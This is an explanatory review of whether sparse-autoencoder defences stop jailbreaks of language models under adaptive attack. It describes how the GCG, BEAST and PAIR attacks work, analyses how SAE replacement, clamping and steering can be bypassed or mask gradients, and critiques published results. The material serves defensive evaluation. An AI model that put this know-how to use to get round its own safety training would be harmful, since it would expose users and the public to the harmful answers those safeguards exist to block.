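# Do sparse-autoencoder defences against jailbreaks survive adaptive attacks?

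## Background: jailbreaks, sparse autoencoders and adaptive attacks

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. Researchers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks, and some recent ones use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active "features". Researchers first used SAEs to interpret language models and only later tried using SAEs to protect them.

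Two papers report promising results for SAE defences. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs into open-weight models and reported jailbreak success rates up to five times lower. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used SAEs to shift selected features and reported a better balance of safety and usefulness than similar methods without an SAE.

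How much such results show depends heavily on the attacker in the test. Suppose a defence cuts the share of successful jailbreaks from 60% to 10%. If the attacker prepared every jailbreak on the undefended model and never had access to the defence, the developer can infer little about how the defended model will hold up once people start attacking it. A 10% success rate is impressive if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and had weeks to get around it.

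### Measuring jailbreaks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer. Something has to decide which answers count as harmful. That is the judge, which can be a trained classifier, a second language model or a simple rule. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the measure as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attacker's inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to one of them, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

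Saiyed and colleagues ran their suffix attacks on HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 involve an image. They range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to judge responses for most of these behaviours. An attack counts as a success if the attacked model clearly tried to comply. Even a keylogger that doesn't run counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's safety separately from its competence.

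Small scoring choices can change ASR a lot. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the phrase-matching judges used in earlier papers, answer length alone could change ASR by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The choice of judge matters just as much. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it rarely raised a false alarm. At the two judges' error rates, if 50 of 100 answers were jailbreaks, the measured ASR would be about 55% with GPT-4 and about 30% with Llama Guard.

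The spread is even wider in Saiyed and colleagues' own data. They ran existing jailbreak prompts on undefended models and scored the answers with three judges. The mean ASR was 23% with the HarmBench classifier, 45% with the WildGuard classifier, and 96% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. Comparing ASR across papers is therefore risky. A before-and-after comparison with one judge and one set of requests is safer, though a judge that errs more on one kind of answer can distort that too.

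### Three attacks that recur

Attacks need different levels of access to the target model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal activations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's probabilities for the next token. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text, like any user of a chatbot.

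*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs white-box access. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to append to the unchanged harmful request, that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Once it has done so, the model tends to carry on and comply. At each step, GCG uses gradients to get a rough estimate of which single-token changes would help, tries a sample of them on the model and keeps the best one. The finished suffixes mostly look like gibberish. On Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, GCG produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. It needs a lot of computation, using around 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' comparison.

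*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, which also builds a suffix but uses no gradients. BEAST is a beam search: it keeps a small pool of partial suffixes, extends each with tokens drawn from the model's next-token predictions, scores the candidates by how probable they make a compliant answer, and keeps the best ones for the next round. Because the tokens come from the model's predictions, the suffixes read more like ordinary text than GCG's do. BEAST needs only next-token probabilities, which puts it at the middle level of access, although Saiyed and colleagues list it among their white-box attacks. In one minute on a single graphics processor, it reached an ASR of 89% on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 9% on Llama 2 of the same size.

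PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), Chao and colleagues' attack, rewrites whole prompts and needs only the target's replies. A second language model, the attacker, writes a prompt meant to get the target to answer a request. The target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new version. The prompts are in readable English and use devices such as role-play or an appeal to authority. In the paper's main tests, PAIR used at most 90 queries per request and jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests, GPT-4 on 48% and Llama 2 on 4%.

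These figures are for old models, so they are better evidence about the attacks than about today's systems. A single ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Chao and colleagues ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and got an ASR of 2%, which on its own might suggest that GCG hardly works on this model. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model and got 31.8%. The two teams used different requests, judges and answer lengths.

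### What a sparse autoencoder does

These language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text token by token. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model often used in work on SAE defences, the vector has 3,584 numbers.

These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of its own coordinate. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other,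 so if there are more features than that, their directions overlap and the features interfere. The interference does little damage as long as only a few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and it should be possible to recover the list.

An SAE is an attempt to do that. Given an activation h, it computes

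z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces the code z, which has one number for each feature and many more entries than h. The function σ sets most of these entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies the direction of each feature that is still active by its number in z and adds the results to give ĥ, a reconstruction of the original activation. Training fits the matrices W and the offsets b on a large collection of activations and leaves the language model unchanged.

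In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, so it favours codes with few non-zero entries and keeps those entries small. A larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction.

SAE variants differ mainly in σ. Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9 for four features.

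- **ReLU**, the basic version, sets negative values to zero, which leaves 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 0.9.
- **TopK** keeps only the k largest values. With k = 1 that leaves 3.0, 0, 0 and 0.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets separately for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5 everywhere, that leaves 3.0, 0, 0 and 0.9.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty in the basic version is a crude approximation of the number of active features and also shrinks those features' values. They favour TopK, which sets the number directly and needs no penalty.

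The average number of features active per token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. Ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 features each are available for Gemma-2-9B. The ones Saiyed and colleagues tested, all at a single layer, have L0 values from 11 to 310.

All SAE variants reconstruct activations imperfectly. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and it can have large effects. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

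In return, researchers get features they can often name. Cunningham and colleagues found some that respond only to apostrophes, and even separate ones for apostrophes in different kinds of contraction. Features that each stand for one thing appeal to people who build defences because they would allow more precise intervention. If many behaviours share every dimension of the residual stream, changing one disturbs the others, and Assogba and colleagues suggest this as a reason why existing defences make models so much less useful.

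### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

Tests of these defences use broadly three kinds of attack. A static attack is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written or collected earlier. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises against one model and tries the result on another; for SAE defences, the first model is often the same model without the SAE. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the defended model and optimises it against that model.

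In an invented example, a model without a defence gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests when the attacker uses optimised suffixes. The developer adds a defence, and three testers try the same 100 requests on the new version.

| Attack | What the tester uses | Harmful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A published list of old jailbreak prompts | 4 |
| Transfer | Suffixes optimised on the undefended model | 15 |
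| Adaptive | A suffix search redesigned for this defence and run on the defended model | 55 |

All three numbers are correct, and they describe the same model. A developer can accurately report a fall from 60% to 15% for suffixes made for the old version, but an attacker has no reason to use only those suffixes against the new version.

A common case falls between the last two rows. A tester runs GCG with its usual settings on the defended model. The gradients pass through the defence, so the suffixes are fitted to the defended model, but nobody has considered how this particular defence might fail. Suppose that gives 30. Researchers disagree about whether to call this test adaptive. Saiyed and colleagues describe GCG and BEAST as adaptive when the search runs on the SAE-equipped model. Nasr and colleagues don't count running an unchanged generic algorithm as an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive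 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a study of defences for image classifiers, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) take the same strict view that an adaptive attack always needs tuning to the defence by hand. The stricter usage seems better here, because a search that takes the defence into account can find attacks that a generic search misses.

The adaptive figure is the one that matters for security because real attackers adapt to the defences they face. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. They also point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence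 fails, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

An adaptive attacker can also fall back on everything the others have. The old prompts and the transferred suffixes are still available, so the fair way to score a set of attacks A is to count a request as broken if any of them breaks it:

worst-case ASR = (1/N) · Σ maxₐ cₐ,ᵢ

where cₐ,ᵢ is 1 if attack a succeeds on request i. This carries over to jailbreaks a rule that Athalye and colleagues recommend for images. If three requests in the example gave way only to transferred suffixes, the worst-case figure would be 58%. It can never be lower than the figure for any single attack. So when an attack on the defended model does worse than suffixes borrowed from another model, the search has probably fallen short. One possible reason is masked gradients, where the gradients mislead the attacker although successful attacks exist.

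One fair objection to such a demanding standard is that a defence is still useful if it makes an attack take a day on a cluster of processors, because the cost will deter many people. Nasr and colleagues don't accept this as security, since one determined attacker can pay for the computing time.

The white-box attacker is also a somewhat artificial figure. Somebody who holds the weights of an open model can remove the SAE instead of attacking through it. The defence makes sense mainly for a model that a company hosts, and there the attacker usually gets only text back. One reason to test against a white-box attacker anyway is that they can do everything a chatbot user can do and more. If the search for attacks is thorough, its success rate is an upper limit on what people with less access could achieve.

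## Three ways to constrain a model with a sparse autoencoder, and what each leaves open

Every SAE defence changes the activation h at a chosen layer of the model and passes the result to the next layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The kind of change determines how much an attacker can still do.

The SAE's encoder E and decoder D reconstruct h as ĥ = D(E(h)), with reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. Researchers have used three operations.

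| Operation | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| SAE replacement | D(E(h)) |
| Feature clamp | D(clamp(E(h))) + e |
| Feature steering | D(E(h) + s) + e |

The clamp function sets the chosen features to preset values and leaves the others unchanged. In the last row, s is a fixed list of shifts, one per feature, with zeros for all but the chosen features.

SAE replacement began as a way to evaluate SAEs, as in Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4. Saiyed and colleagues use it as a defence. Because layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, everything that reaches the later layers during replacement has to go through the SAE.

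Replacement is the only operation in the table that discards the reconstruction error e, which can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

Feature clamping and feature steering both add the SAE's reconstruction error, e, back to its output, so if the defender changes no features, D(E(h)) + e is exactly h, however poor the SAE is. The clamp formula follows *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026). A clamp at zero switches a feature off, but a clamp can also keep a feature active. In their main refusal experiment, Cui and colleagues fix features associated with refusal at 3.0 so that the model refuses more.

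Researchers use these names loosely. Templeton and colleagues fix a feature at a set value and keep the error, which is a clamp by the table's definitions, but they call it feature steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, classes both adding a fixed vector and clamping as steering. The difference matters for security because an attacker faces a different problem in each case.

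### Steering adds one constant vector

Feature steering appears to take place among the SAE's features. In an appendix, Assogba and colleagues show that the SAE drops out of the calculation once the defender has fixed the features and the strength. Their shift is

s = α(m ⊙ Δ)

Here Δ lists each feature's average difference in value between a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. The list m has a one for each chosen feature and a zero for every other, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α sets the strength.

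The derivation needs only the fact that the decoder is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Because D(z) = W_dec z + b_dec,

D(z + s) = W_dec z + W_dec s + b_dec = D(z) + W_dec s

Now put the error back:

D(z + s) + e = D(z) + W_dec s + h − D(z) = h + W_dec s

The two copies of D(z) cancel, so the next layer receives h + v, where v = W_dec s. The vector v is the same for every prompt, and the defender can compute it in advance.

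Assogba and colleagues compared the two calculations on four models, at about 15,800 token positions per model. The average relative difference was below 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. The short version took about 0.07 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 for the full pass through the SAE.

The result holds only if the shift is the same for every prompt and nothing cuts values off afterwards. A defence that steered harder on suspicious prompts, or that reset negative feature values to zero after shifting them, would not reduce to a constant vector.

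The SAE therefore contributes only the choice of the steering vector v. Wu and colleagues describe SAEs as a scalable way to discover such vectors without labelled data. Both SAE steering and ordinary steering add a vector, so if SAE steering works better, as Assogba and colleagues report, the advantage must come from a better vector.

Steering therefore doesn't narrow the range of activations available to an attacker. Let R be the set of activations that some prompt can produce at the chosen layer. After steering, the next layer receives activations from R + v, which has the same size, shape and number of dimensions as R. The difference between any two prompts' activations also stays the same. The derivative of h + v with respect to h is the identity matrix, so gradients pass through the steering step unaltered, and the step itself cannot mask them.

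Steering can still protect a model because an attacker controls the activations only indirectly, through the text. If harmful answers come from some region of activation space, the shift may move the activations of known jailbreaks out of that region while moving those of few other prompts into it. Only testing can show how many prompts it moves in. Because later layers rescale their input, a defender could also choose a v large enough to drown out the differences between prompts, but this would drown out ordinary users' requests as well.

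### A clamp adds a vector that depends on the input

The same cancellation works for a feature clamp. Let dᵢ be column i of W_dec, which is the direction of feature i, and let cᵢ be the value at which the defender fixes it. If S is the set of clamped features, the next layer receives

h + Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ) dᵢ, summed over i in S

If a feature's activation is 5, clamping it to 0 subtracts 5dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The same clamp has no effect on a harmful prompt that leaves the feature inactive, but a clamp at 3 would add 3dᵢ, exactly as steering would.

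A clamp does block something, because it removes variation that the encoder would have read as a change in the clamped features. The amount is easy to bound. Let wᵢ be row i of W_enc, the direction along which the encoder reads feature i. As long as no feature switches on or off, a small move δ in h changes the output by

δ − Σ (wᵢ · δ) dᵢ, summed over the features in S that are active

Any move orthogonal to those wᵢ passes through unchanged. Clamping 20 features in Gemma-2-9B leaves at least 3,564 of the 3,584 dimensions unconstrained. Cui and colleagues search in this kind of unconstrained space, and in their refusal experiments the suppressed behaviour returned mainly through the restored reconstruction error.

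### Replacement passes only a few directions at a time

Under SAE replacement, no error term carries a move past the SAE. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, give a convenient way to see what gets through. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all do the same thing to the encoder's raw scores: they keep the scores of the active features and set the rest to zero. Let A be the set of active features, and let P be the diagonal matrix with a one for each feature in A and a zero for every other. Then

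ĥ = W_dec P (W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

While A stays the same, P is constant and the whole expression is affine in h. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) contains the same observation. The Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives showing how a small change in h changes ĥ, is therefore

J = W_dec P W_enc = Σ dᵢ wᵢᵀ, summed over i in A

Each term in the sum takes the dot product of h with wᵢ and multiplies dᵢ by the result, so it acts on h as a rank-one matrix. The sum therefore has rank at most the number of active features. For a TopK SAE, the limit is k. It can be lower because some versions also apply ReLU to the k largest scores, and fewer than k of those may be positive, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets out.

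The limit is tight in practice. With the sparsest of Saiyed and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, small changes to a typical token's activation can alter the SAE's output in only about 11 independent directions, or 0.3% of the model's dimensions. With the least sparse, the share is about 9%. Changes in the remaining directions have no effect until the set of active latents changes.

This bears directly on a gradient-based attack such as GCG. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to ĥ. The gradient with respect to h is

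Jᵀg = Σ (dᵢ · g) wᵢ, summed over i in A

Inactive features are missing from this sum. Activating a feature that sits just below its threshold may be enough for a jailbreak to succeed, but the gradient is the same as if that feature did not exist. Saiyed and colleagues stress that their SAE layer is "fully differentiable", but even if that were strictly true, the gradient could omit the features the attacker most needs to find.

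The 11-dimension limit applies to one token and one active set, not to the whole model. A suffix of 20 tokens, the length that Saiyed and colleagues used for GCG, gives an attacker 20 activations to influence. Different text also activates different features. Budd and colleagues count the possible active sets of a TopK SAE as the number of ways to choose k features from the full list. With 16,384 features and k = 11, there could be up to about 6 × 10³⁸ active sets, each with its own few directions. The reconstructions that an attacker can reach therefore form a huge number of low-dimensional sheets in activation space. The rank argument limits the dimension of each sheet, but it doesn't show whether any of them passes through a region that produces harmful answers.

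### Crossing a threshold can produce a jump

The reconstruction from a ReLU SAE changes continuously with its input, because a feature that switches on starts from zero. But Budd and colleagues point out that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are discontinuous where the set of active features changes.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE. If a feature's threshold is 0.5 and its raw score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its value goes from 0 to 0.51, and ĥ jumps by 0.51 times that feature's direction. In a TopK SAE, ĥ jumps when one feature overtakes another for the last of the k places, because one direction replaces the other.

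A third type, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations during training. When the SAE is in use, it applies a fixed threshold instead, as JumpReLU does.

These details matter for the published tests of SAE replacement. Saiyed and colleagues write their encoder with ReLU, but the SAE they list for Gemma-2-2B comes from a release that Assogba and colleagues list as JumpReLU. If Saiyed and colleagues ran it as JumpReLU, their defended model has jumps, and "fully differentiable" is not quite right. Steering avoids this problem with any type of SAE, because the SAE cancels out.

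Missing gradients had already caused trouble in training these SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to train the thresholds, but a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the active set unchanged, so the sparsity penalty and the reconstruction error stay the same and the gradient is zero. They replaced the true derivative with an artificial one that is non-zero in a narrow window around the threshold, and training then worked. Attackers can use similar substitutes, so a zero gradient is a serious obstacle for an attacker who runs standard software but a smaller one for an attacker who knows the thresholds.

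### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy SAE illustrates these consequences. Its input activations have two coordinates, and its three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no offsets, and the SAE keeps only the feature with the highest score.

If h = (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The first feature scores highest, so the autoencoder keeps only that one. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the error is (0, 1).

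If the second coordinate of h rises while the first stays at 3, the first feature's score stays at 3 and the third feature's score rises, overtaking the first when the second coordinate passes 1.5. Up to that point, replacement gives (3, 0). Just past it, the third feature has a score of about 3, and the output jumps to about 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).

The next table compares replacement with clamping and steering, which both add the reconstruction error back. The defender treats the second feature as the dangerous one and either clamps it at zero or steers it down by 0.5.

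| h | Replacement | Clamp second feature at 0 | Steer second feature by −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 0.5) |
| (3, 1.4) | (3, 0) | (3, 1.4) | (3, 0.9) |
| (3, 1.6) | (1.85, 2.46) | (3, 1.6) | (3, 1.1) |
| (3, 2) | (2.04, 2.72) | (3, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

When the reconstruction error is added back, every small change in h passes through in full. Clamping the second feature to zero changes nothing in any row, because that feature is never selected and is already zero. Before the jump, the error contains the entire second coordinate. Steering lowers the second coordinate by 0.5 in every row, but an attacker can offset this by raising h by another 0.5.

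Replacement is harder to judge. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever the second coordinate that the next layer receives is above 2. An attacker starts at (3, 1). Without a defence, the gradient points towards a higher second coordinate, and the attack succeeds once that coordinate passes 2. With replacement, the Jacobian at (3, 1) has a one in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the gradient for the second coordinate is zero and an attacker who follows it never moves. Yet the attack would succeed as soon as the second coordinate passed 1.5, because the output would jump to (1.8, 2.4). The defended model is easier to break than the original, but a tester who relied on gradients would report a lower ASR. An input made for the undefended model, such as (3, 2.1), would also succeed. A transferred attack can therefore beat one optimised on the defended model when gradients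 are masked.

Replacement becomes a real barrier if one assumption changes. Suppose the harmful answer requires the next layer to receive a point within 0.8 of (3, 2). Without a defence, the attacker can achieve this by raising the second coordinate from 1 to 1.2. With replacement, every possible output is a multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8). The nearest such point to (3, 2) is (2.04, 2.72), which is 1.2 away, so no input can produce the harmful answer.

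An attacker who starts at (3, 1) and follows gradients cannot tell the two cases apart, because the gradient for the second coordinate is zero in both. So in both cases the attack stalls and the measured ASR drops.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that masking does not explain their results, because the fall in ASR persists when the attacker has full access to gradients. But the toy attacker also has full access to gradients, and in the first case that access does not help. Their report that ASR also falls under BEAST, a gradient-free attack, is better evidence against masking.

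Real attacks also get stuck less easily than the toy attack. GCG swaps whole tokens, and one swap can change an activation enough that the search may cross a threshold by chance. But both GCG and BEAST choose among candidates by comparing scores, which gives them little guidance where most candidates score about the same. To tell whether a defence blocks attacks or only makes working ones hard to find, a tester would need a search that deliberately looks for inputs that switch inactive features on.

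## The case that a sparse bottleneck makes jailbreaks harder to find

The geometry of SAE replacement doesn't settle whether it blocks jailbreaks or only makes them harder for a search to find. Saiyed and colleagues investigated this by putting ready-made SAEs into six open models and running two standard suffix attacks on them. The attacks produced far fewer harmful answers than without the SAEs. The researchers also tracked how the SAE changed the search for suffixes, and think the defence works because it leaves an attacker fewer useful ways to change the model's activations.

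### The experiment and its main result

The models were Gemma-2 (2B, 9B and 27B), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Saiyed and colleagues used one previously released SAE per model, with about 16,000 to 131,000 features, at an intermediate layer such as layer 12 of the smallest Gemma or layer 50 of the largest Llama. To test depth, they added a seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, because a matched set of SAEs exists for many of its layers.

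The attacker had white-box access, and gradients passed through the SAE. GCG optimised a 20-token suffix for 500 steps. BEAST also built 20-token suffixes, keeping 15 candidates after each round and trying 15 next tokens for each. Each model received about 218 HarmBench requests in three forms: with no suffix, with a suffix optimised on the undefended model, and with a suffix optimised on the model with the SAE.

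The headline figures are medians across the six models, for suffixes optimised on the same version of the model that the test then used.

| Attack | Median ASR without SAE | Median ASR with SAE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55.0% | 19.05% | 0.0087 |
| BEAST | 19.35% | 9.7% | 0.041 |

GCG did worse against the defended versions of all six models, and BEAST did worse against five of the six. The medians fell by factors of about 2.9 for GCG and 2.0 for BEAST, so the "up to 5×" in the paper's abstract is not typical.

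The paper is inconsistent about which attack these medians describe. A table presents them as results for suffixes optimised on the model under test, but a chart caption presents the same numbers as transfer from the undefended model. The results for individual models suggest that the table is right. They give exactly the reported medians for BEAST and close to the reported medians for GCG, at 53.2% and 20.0%, whereas GCG suffixes transferred from the undefended models would give a median of about 14% with the SAE. If so, the evidence for the defence is stronger, because suffixes optimised with the SAE in place are a harder test than suffixes optimised without it. But GCG and BEAST ran in their usual form, so this is still a weaker test than an attack designed around the SAE.

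### Suffixes also transfer less well

An attacker who can't access a company's model can build a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on the company's. Saiyed and colleagues tested the suffixes built on each model against the others. The table gives the median ASR across pairs of models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Suffix optimised on | Tried on | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
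| Undefended | Undefended | 8.75% (6.25–13.75) | 15.25% (11.85–19.30) |
| Defended | Defended | 2.65% (1.25–8.20) | 5.35% (3.15–9.15) |
| Undefended | Defended | 7.50% (2.50–10.00) | 8.20% (5.20–11.00) |
| Defended | Undefended | 12.65% (11.00–17.90) | 11.90% (9.40–16.95) |

The top two rows cover 30 pairs of different models. The bottom two cover 36 because they also pair each model with its other version, and suffixes tend to transfer better within those added pairs. So the fair comparisons are between the top two rows and between the bottom two.

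In the top half, transfer falls by about two-thirds under both attacks when every model has an SAE. This is a good result for the defence because, if each company put an SAE in its model, a suffix that worked on one model would rarely work on another.

In the bottom half, suffixes built on undefended models do relatively badly against defended ones, while suffixes built through an SAE do better against undefended ones. Saiyed and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the SAE changes the geometry of transferable attacks and doesn't merely filter outputs. A simpler explanation is possible, because the undefended models were more compliant to begin with. Given the plain requests, they produced harmful answers 30.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.0% with the SAE. A target that already answers more harmful requests will look easier to transfer to, whatever the suffix does.

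### Sparser codes and earlier layers stop more transferred suffixes

If the SAE works as a bottleneck, a sparser one should protect better. Saiyed and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B by changing only the sparsity of the SAE at layer 20. GCG suffixes had an attack success rate of 77.3% on the undefended model.

| L0 | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended suffix on defended model | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
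| Defended suffix on undefended model | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

The ASR of undefended suffixes on the defended model rises at every step, which Saiyed and colleagues call a dose-response relationship. They report the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, where ASR is 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256. But each figure is based on about 218 requests, so the difference is between one success and five. That is too few to show much, so the evidence for the relationship comes almost entirely from Gemma.

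The SAE gave less protection at later layers. On Gemma-2-9B, undefended suffixes succeeded against 0.9% of requests with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was 0.0% at layer 7, 32.4% at layer 19 and 59.6% at layer 23, which was no better than the 58.8% without an SAE. On Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed at or below 0.9% up to layer 19 and rose to 7.3% at layer 23. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that an early SAE disrupts an attack before its features have fully formed. They recommend intermediate layers, because very early or very late SAEs can disturb the model's ordinary behaviour.

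All of these sparsity and depth results come from transfer attacks, which Saiyed and colleagues chose because they considered transfer their main signal of robustness. But transfer ASR depends both on how hard the defended model is to attack and on how closely it resembles the model on which the attacker built the suffix. An SAE with a higher L0 generally reconstructs activations better, so the defended model behaves more like the original. With a perfect SAE, suffixes built on the undefended model would work as well as they did before. The ASR of these suffixes would therefore rise with L0 even if every version of the defended model were equally easy to break with suffixes built on that version. The bottom row also fits this reading, since its values mostly rise as the two versions become more alike.

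Three further details make the transfer figures hard to read as security.

- With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of requests with no suffix at all, against 0.9% with a transferred suffix. An attacker would simply have left the suffix out.
- The choice of SAE can matter more than its sparsity. With the SAE from the main experiment, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, undefended suffixes had an ASR of 22.5%. With a different release at the same layer, for the depth tests, they had 0.5%.
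- GCG suffixes are brittle in general. Saiyed and colleagues cite an earlier defence that adds random noise to a model's input embeddings, and which cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 94% to 0%. Noise involves no features and no sparse code, so stopping a ready-made suffix isn't good evidence for either.

A stronger version of the dose-response test would optimise new suffixes at each level of sparsity. If the attack success rate still rose from near zero to over 20%, resemblance to the original model could not explain the rise.

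### The search moves less and ends up worse off

The evidence on optimisation addresses the question more directly, because here the attacker targets the defended model. Saiyed and colleagues recorded GCG's gradients during 218 pairs of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, one with the SAE and one without. Each gradient is a matrix with a row for every suffix token. They compared successive gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

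| Measure | Llama without SAE | Llama with SAE | Gemma-2-9B without SAE | Gemma-2-9B with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Attack loss | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Effective rank of the gradient | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Largest singular value relative to the second | 24.0 | 28.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The attack loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If the loss is the usual average over the tokens of that opening, a rise from 0.82 to 1.08 means the typical probability per token drops from about 44% to 34%. On Gemma it drops from about 68% to 54%. So GCG makes less progress in the same number of steps on both models.

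Higher gradient similarity means that GCG follows nearly the same gradient at each step. Combined with a higher loss, this seems to indicate stagnation, with GCG repeatedly trying changes that don't help, and Saiyed and colleagues interpret it this way. Without the higher loss, similar gradients would be a good sign in many optimisation problems because they suggest a smooth slope.

They also argue that the SAE squeezes the gradient into fewer directions, but the support for this is weaker. Effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions carry the gradient's strength, fell by 9% on Llama but didn't change significantly on Gemma. The gap between the two largest singular values didn't change significantly either. Even without an SAE, a single direction accounted for about 98% of the variance in the gradients on both models, so the SAE had little room to narrow them further.

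Saiyed and colleagues listed the SAE features that each suffix activated most strongly. They compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Suffixes had an average index of 0.36 with each other and 0.09 with random text. If each list held 100 features, two suffixes would share about 53, and a suffix and a random text about 17. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why suffixes transfer between models.

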